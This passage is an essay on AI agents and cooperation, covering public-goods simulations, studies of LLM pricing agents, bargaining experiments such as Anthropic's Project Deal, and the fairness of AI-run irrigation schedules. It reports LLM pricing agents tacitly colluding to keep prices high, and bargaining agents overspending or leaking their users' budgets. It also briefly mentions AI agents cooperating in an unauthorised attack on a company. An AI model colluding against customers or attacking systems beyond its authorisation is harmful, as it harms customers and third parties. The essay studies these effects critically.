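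A player who contributes 1 gets back r/5 from it, so without AI agents a selfish player contributes only if r is at least 5. Hintze and Adami tested three policies to see whether AI agents could lower this threshold.

- *Mandatory cooperation*: the AI agents always contributed. This increased the total number of contributions, but the players themselves needed the same multiplier as before. A partner who contributes whatever you do makes you richer, but gives you no reason to contribute.
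- *Player control*: each player could set how often the AI agents around her contributed. Below the threshold, players evolved to make these agents contribute while they kept their own money. This cost them nothing, because the agents paid for their own contributions.
- *Imitation*: the AI agents contributed with the same probability as the player at the centre of the group.

Only imitation lowered the threshold. Suppose each of a player's four partners is an imitator with probability ρ. If she contributes, she gets r/5 from her own contribution and, on average, another 4ρ × r/5 from the imitators' contributions. Contributing is worthwhile when these add up to at least 1, which means

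r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

| Share of partners who are imitators | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

In the usual four-player game with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player would gain by contributing if two of her three partners imitated her. She would give up 10 tokens and receive 12, with 4 coming from her own contribution and 8 from the imitators'. An imitator works like the conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma.

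In the 2024 version of the paper covered by The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, players who controlled the AI contributed at the same multipliers as they did without AI. They were no more selfish than before, but they could now exploit the machines. The article's claim that letting people control the AI "backfired" is therefore too strong, at least for this version.

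The simulation explains why unconditional generosity is a weak incentive, but it can't predict how people will behave. As Hintze and Adami acknowledge, their players respond only to payoffs, while people also have emotions and follow norms. The imitators also know the exact probability that a player will contribute, whereas a real machine would have to infer it from her past choices.

The model also leaves out what owners give up when their machines contribute. Hintze and Adami give the example of a self-driving car that lets another driver merge, and point out that the merging driver loses nothing by the wait. The passenger in the waiting car does lose time, however. Cooperation could therefore rise because the machines make one group of people worse off to benefit another.

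Other research is more mixed. Hintze and Adami found that more imitators always helped, but Fu, Chen and Christakis, in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, found in a different mathematical model that an intermediate share of AI agents promotes cooperation best. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people in an experiment cooperated more when an artificial agent played for them, though the effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. Delegation may have looked better here partly because each agent played for its own user, whereas the players in the simulation controlled the machines around them. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people cooperated more with fair agents than with agents that almost always cooperated, which is consistent with the case for conditional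 behaviour.

Technology can plausibly increase cooperation, although the evidence for imitation is still theoretical. Hintze and Adami mention worries about manipulation and consent, but suggest that people might easily accept imitating agents because cooperation is in everyone's interest. Cooperation may benefit everyone in the group, but it can harm people outside the group.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

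Suppose two shops buy identical kettles for £6 each, and 100 customers would each pay up to £10 for one. If both shops charge £10, they share the customers and earn £200 each. If one lowers its price to £9, it sells all 100 kettles and earns £300. Each shop therefore has a reason to undercut the other, and competition pushes the price towards £6. The shops can solve this social dilemma by both keeping the price at £10, but their customers then pay up to £400 more in total.

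Software can learn to cooperate like this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each choice will eventually earn. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, a period of low prices followed as punishment before the sellers gradually returned to cooperating.

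Such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that they would collude in practice. Language models don't need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

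Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

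The researchers also tested whether concern about price wars helped to keep prices high. Some agents had written that they wanted to avoid a price war, so the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence saying this. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that the concern did contribute. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products coordinated in another way, by dividing the market between them.

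Collusion may be harder when the sellers differ, as real companies do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several combinations of agents, mostly based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising its profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
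| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning agent | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some differences between sellers protected customers, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a competitor did not always help customers either, since prices were even higher with three sellers than with two. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could restrict data-sharing between sellers and encourage companies to use different pricing algorithms.

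How a company connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, a setting where most conventional learning programs end up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that set a new price every period and saw their rival's full price history could keep prices high when they played against each other. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, gave a probability for each possible price, which the software used to draw prices. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

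An engineer may therefore be able to protect customers by giving an agent less information or asking it for a different kind of answer. But the seller usually chooses the design, and earns more if prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine how companies deploy their agents, as well as the model and its instructions.

AI agents might also help customers. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents that can search more easily, or know more about products, could make sellers compete harder. Whether customers gain or lose overall will depend on both their own agents and the sellers' agents. A measure of how well the sellers' agents cooperate would not show which of these happens. The hundreds of AI agents that cooperated in an unauthorised attack on another company's systems in July 2026 would also have scored highly on such a measure.

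### Better agents get better deals

Fairness is also a problem between the people who make a deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the list price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. They could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

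Zhu and colleagues then compared negotiations between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with negotiations where one side had a weaker model. Sellers with weaker agents received 7–14% less for the same items, and buyers with weaker agents paid 1–2% more. They describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but they calculated it as a percentage of the price, so the percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If an item costs the seller £80 and sells for £100, a 14% lower price reduces her profit from £20 to £6. The comparison covers only 39 cases, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so real estate must have had a large influence on the averages.

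Some agents also failed to follow their instructions. The smaller of two Qwen models exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, more often when the budget was low. When the budget was high, agents tended to accept an offer sooner, and some revealed the budget to the seller and then paid more than the list price. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But users with weaker agents could still get worse deals than users with stronger ones.

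Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) later tested bargaining over real belongings. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100 and told the AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then bargained for them without asking for approval. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, all the agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

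Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison, without telling the employees which version was real or how the versions differed. In two of the three, each employee was equally likely to be represented by Opus or by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average across the four versions, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, because half of all items sold for $12 or less. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

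The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from the company that made both models, trading small items with colleagues, so people might look more closely at a deal over a salary or a house. Still, the result shows that users' satisfaction is weak evidence of a fair division. Someone who sells her bicycle for $38 may be pleased if she doesn't know that a better agent would have got $65.

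A platform could reduce this inequality by giving everyone the same agent, but the agents would still start from what their users told them. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, almost entirely because they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Some may have had better things to sell, and others may have been more confident. Equally skilled agents can't tell whether someone asks for little because she is content or because she has learned not to expect more.

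### What designers leave out

Even if the division is fair, the people affected may need other reasons to accept it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that many technical solutions fail because of abstraction, which means describing part of a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Programmers need abstraction to build large systems. But fairness and due process depend on people and institutions, and a designer who leaves these out can't make the system fair by improving the part that remains.

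Selbst and colleagues wrote about machine-learning systems that make decisions about people and identified five errors. The same errors can occur when AI agents help people cooperate, for example when farmers along an irrigation canal use them to divide the water.

| Error | What the designer overlooks | Example on the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Framing trap | Part of the system in which fairness matters | The agents represent the farmers but not the village below them, whose wells dry up |
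| Portability trap | A solution made for one social setting may do harm in another | A schedule from a canal with only rice farmers leaves another canal's cattle without water for days |
| Formalism trap | No formula contains the full meaning of fairness, which people can dispute | The agents give every hectare the same amount of water, while the farmers disagree about whether those who dug the canal deserve more |
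| Ripple effect trap | The technology changes the social system around it | The farmers stop holding the weekly meetings where they also settled quarrels |
| Solutionism trap | The best solution may not involve technology | The canal leaks half its water, and repairing it would help more than a better schedule |

A designer who notices these errors can correct some of them technically, for example by adding the village to the model or retraining the agents for cattle. The formalism trap is harder to fix, because the farmers disagree about what the system should aim for. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* suggests that designers ask whether their technology will favour values they can quantify over those they can't. On the canal, litres are much easier to measure than a family's claim to the channel its grandparents dug.

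These choices also distribute power. Whoever has the agents represent the farmers but not the village gives only the farmers a say. Whoever writes the agents' instructions can affect what strangers pay, as Fish and colleagues showed by changing a few words about profit and sales. The designer needn't intend any of this, and the people who lose may not know that anyone made a choice. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who warned companies that blaming the model doesn't count as compliance.

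Somebody has to decide what a system includes, just as somebody has to draft a law. The legitimacy of designers' power depends on whether the people affected can find out about these choices, challenge them, and replace the people who make them. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers focus on the process rather than on delivering a finished solution, and that they model people as well as machines.

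Anthropic's market shows that people can agree to take part in a system without agreeing to all its terms. The employees volunteered knowing that their agents would bargain without them, but not that some agents would run on a weaker model. This did no lasting harm, because Anthropic gave everyone Opus in the market whose deals were carried out. If a commercial platform gave some users a weaker model without telling them, they would have agreed to use an AI agent, but not a worse one than other users had.

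### What technology makes possible

The strongest technical reply is that some just arrangements can't exist without technology. Suppose the farmer at the lower end of the canal wants to plant tomatoes, which need water in August. The farmer above her promises to let the water through, but both know that in a dry August he will have a strong reason to keep it. A court might award her compensation a year later, but by then she may have lost the farm. So she plants something less valuable.

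A gate that opens automatically on agreed dates would solve this problem, as long as he couldn't tamper with it. She could plant her tomatoes and share some of the extra income with him. The gate would make his promise credible and protect her from a neighbour in a stronger position. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested also earned far more when they could agree on binding contracts.

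Software can also make auditing easier. Fish and colleagues could return an agent to an earlier moment, change its notes, and see whether its price changed. If regulators had similar access to a company's pricing agents, they could test for collusion in the same way. They can't do this with human directors, because nobody can repeat a meeting with one sentence removed. It is also easier to check how much water farmers take with a meter than by asking their neighbours.

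Institutions that don't use such technology also fail. Council members can favour their relatives, inspectors can take bribes, and companies fixed prices long before they had software to do it. Courts may be too expensive for small claims. A fair critic should therefore compare an AI system with the institution people actually have. If the present council lets its members' friends take extra water, even an imperfect automatic gate may be more just.

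This reply argues convincingly that technology is sometimes necessary, but it doesn't show that technology is sufficient, because the gate will enforce any schedule it is given. The farmers could use it to withhold water from the village with perfect reliability, while a human gatekeeper might have let some through when the village complained. Similarly, a meter can show who broke the agreement, but not whether the agreement was fair.

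A better algorithm could also choose the schedule, but only after someone had made four decisions.

### Four decisions that no algorithm settles

Suppose the canal serves two farms. With a good schedule, their combined harvests are worth 120, which the farmers can divide in any way by paying each other. If they can't agree, the upstream farmer takes all the water he wants and earns 60, while the downstream farmer earns 20. Agreement therefore creates a gain of 40. An algorithm that uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two farmers' gains, gives each an extra 20, so the upstream farmer ends with 80 and the downstream farmer with 40.

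**Who counts as a party?** If the farmers left the village enough water for its fish ponds, the village would gain 30 and the farmers' harvests would fall by 20. Together they would be better off by 10, but an algorithm that represents only the farmers would not count the village's gain. A wider search could identify everyone whose water would change, but it could not determine whether someone who enjoys walking by the river should have a say, or who should speak for people not yet born. The group can't settle these questions by voting, because it would first have to decide who may vote.

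**What happens if talks fail?** Now suppose the law gives both farms equal turns with the water whenever they can't agree, so that each would earn 40 without a deal. An agreement still adds 40 in total, and the algorithm still splits that gain equally, so both farmers end with 60. The law has moved 20 from the upstream farmer to the downstream farmer without changing the algorithm or the harvest. His earlier advantage came only from where his land lies. A better negotiating agent can help a weak party get a little more, but changing what happens without a deal may help her much more. Employees in Anthropic's market lost little when a deal failed, since they kept their bicycle or their money, but a farmer who loses her water can't wait for a better offer.

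**Which standard of fairness applies?** Nash's standard starts from the old arrangement and gives the upstream farmer 80 and the other farmer 40. Dividing the harvest equally would give each of them 60, which leaves the upstream farmer no better off than without a deal. If two people live on the upstream farm and six on the other, an equal amount per person would give the farms 30 and 90, and the upstream farmer would refuse. An algorithm can calculate all three divisions and predict who will accept them, but it can't show whether his refusal is a good reason to reject the last one. That depends on whether he has a right to the water he would take without a deal.

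**Who may change the rules?** If every change needs both farmers' agreement, the upstream farmer can block any change to a rule that favours him. If the village also gets a vote, it and one farmer could outvote the other every time. The company that supplies the software could also be allowed to change the rules, and it may be able to change the results without doing so. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once the researchers took asking prices into account, but the choice of model did. If the same is true on the canal, the supplier could affect the farmers' water more by replacing the model than the farmers could by changing their instructions.

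People could ask an AI system for advice on any of these decisions, and might get good advice. They could even agree to let it decide. But they would then have to settle whose agreement was needed, what would happen if any of those people refused, how to judge the system's decisions, and who could take the power back. Any procedure for settling these questions raises them again, whether it relies on an algorithm, a committee, a court or a constitution. People usually stop this regress by relying on an institution that they already accept, or that somebody is strong enough to impose.

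This is one reason the farmers' weekly meetings matter even if the agents produce better schedules. As long as the farmers can switch the system off and agree on a timetable themselves, they have some control over the supplier, whether or not they understand its model. If the meetings stopped years ago and nobody remembers how to divide the water, that control may be gone.
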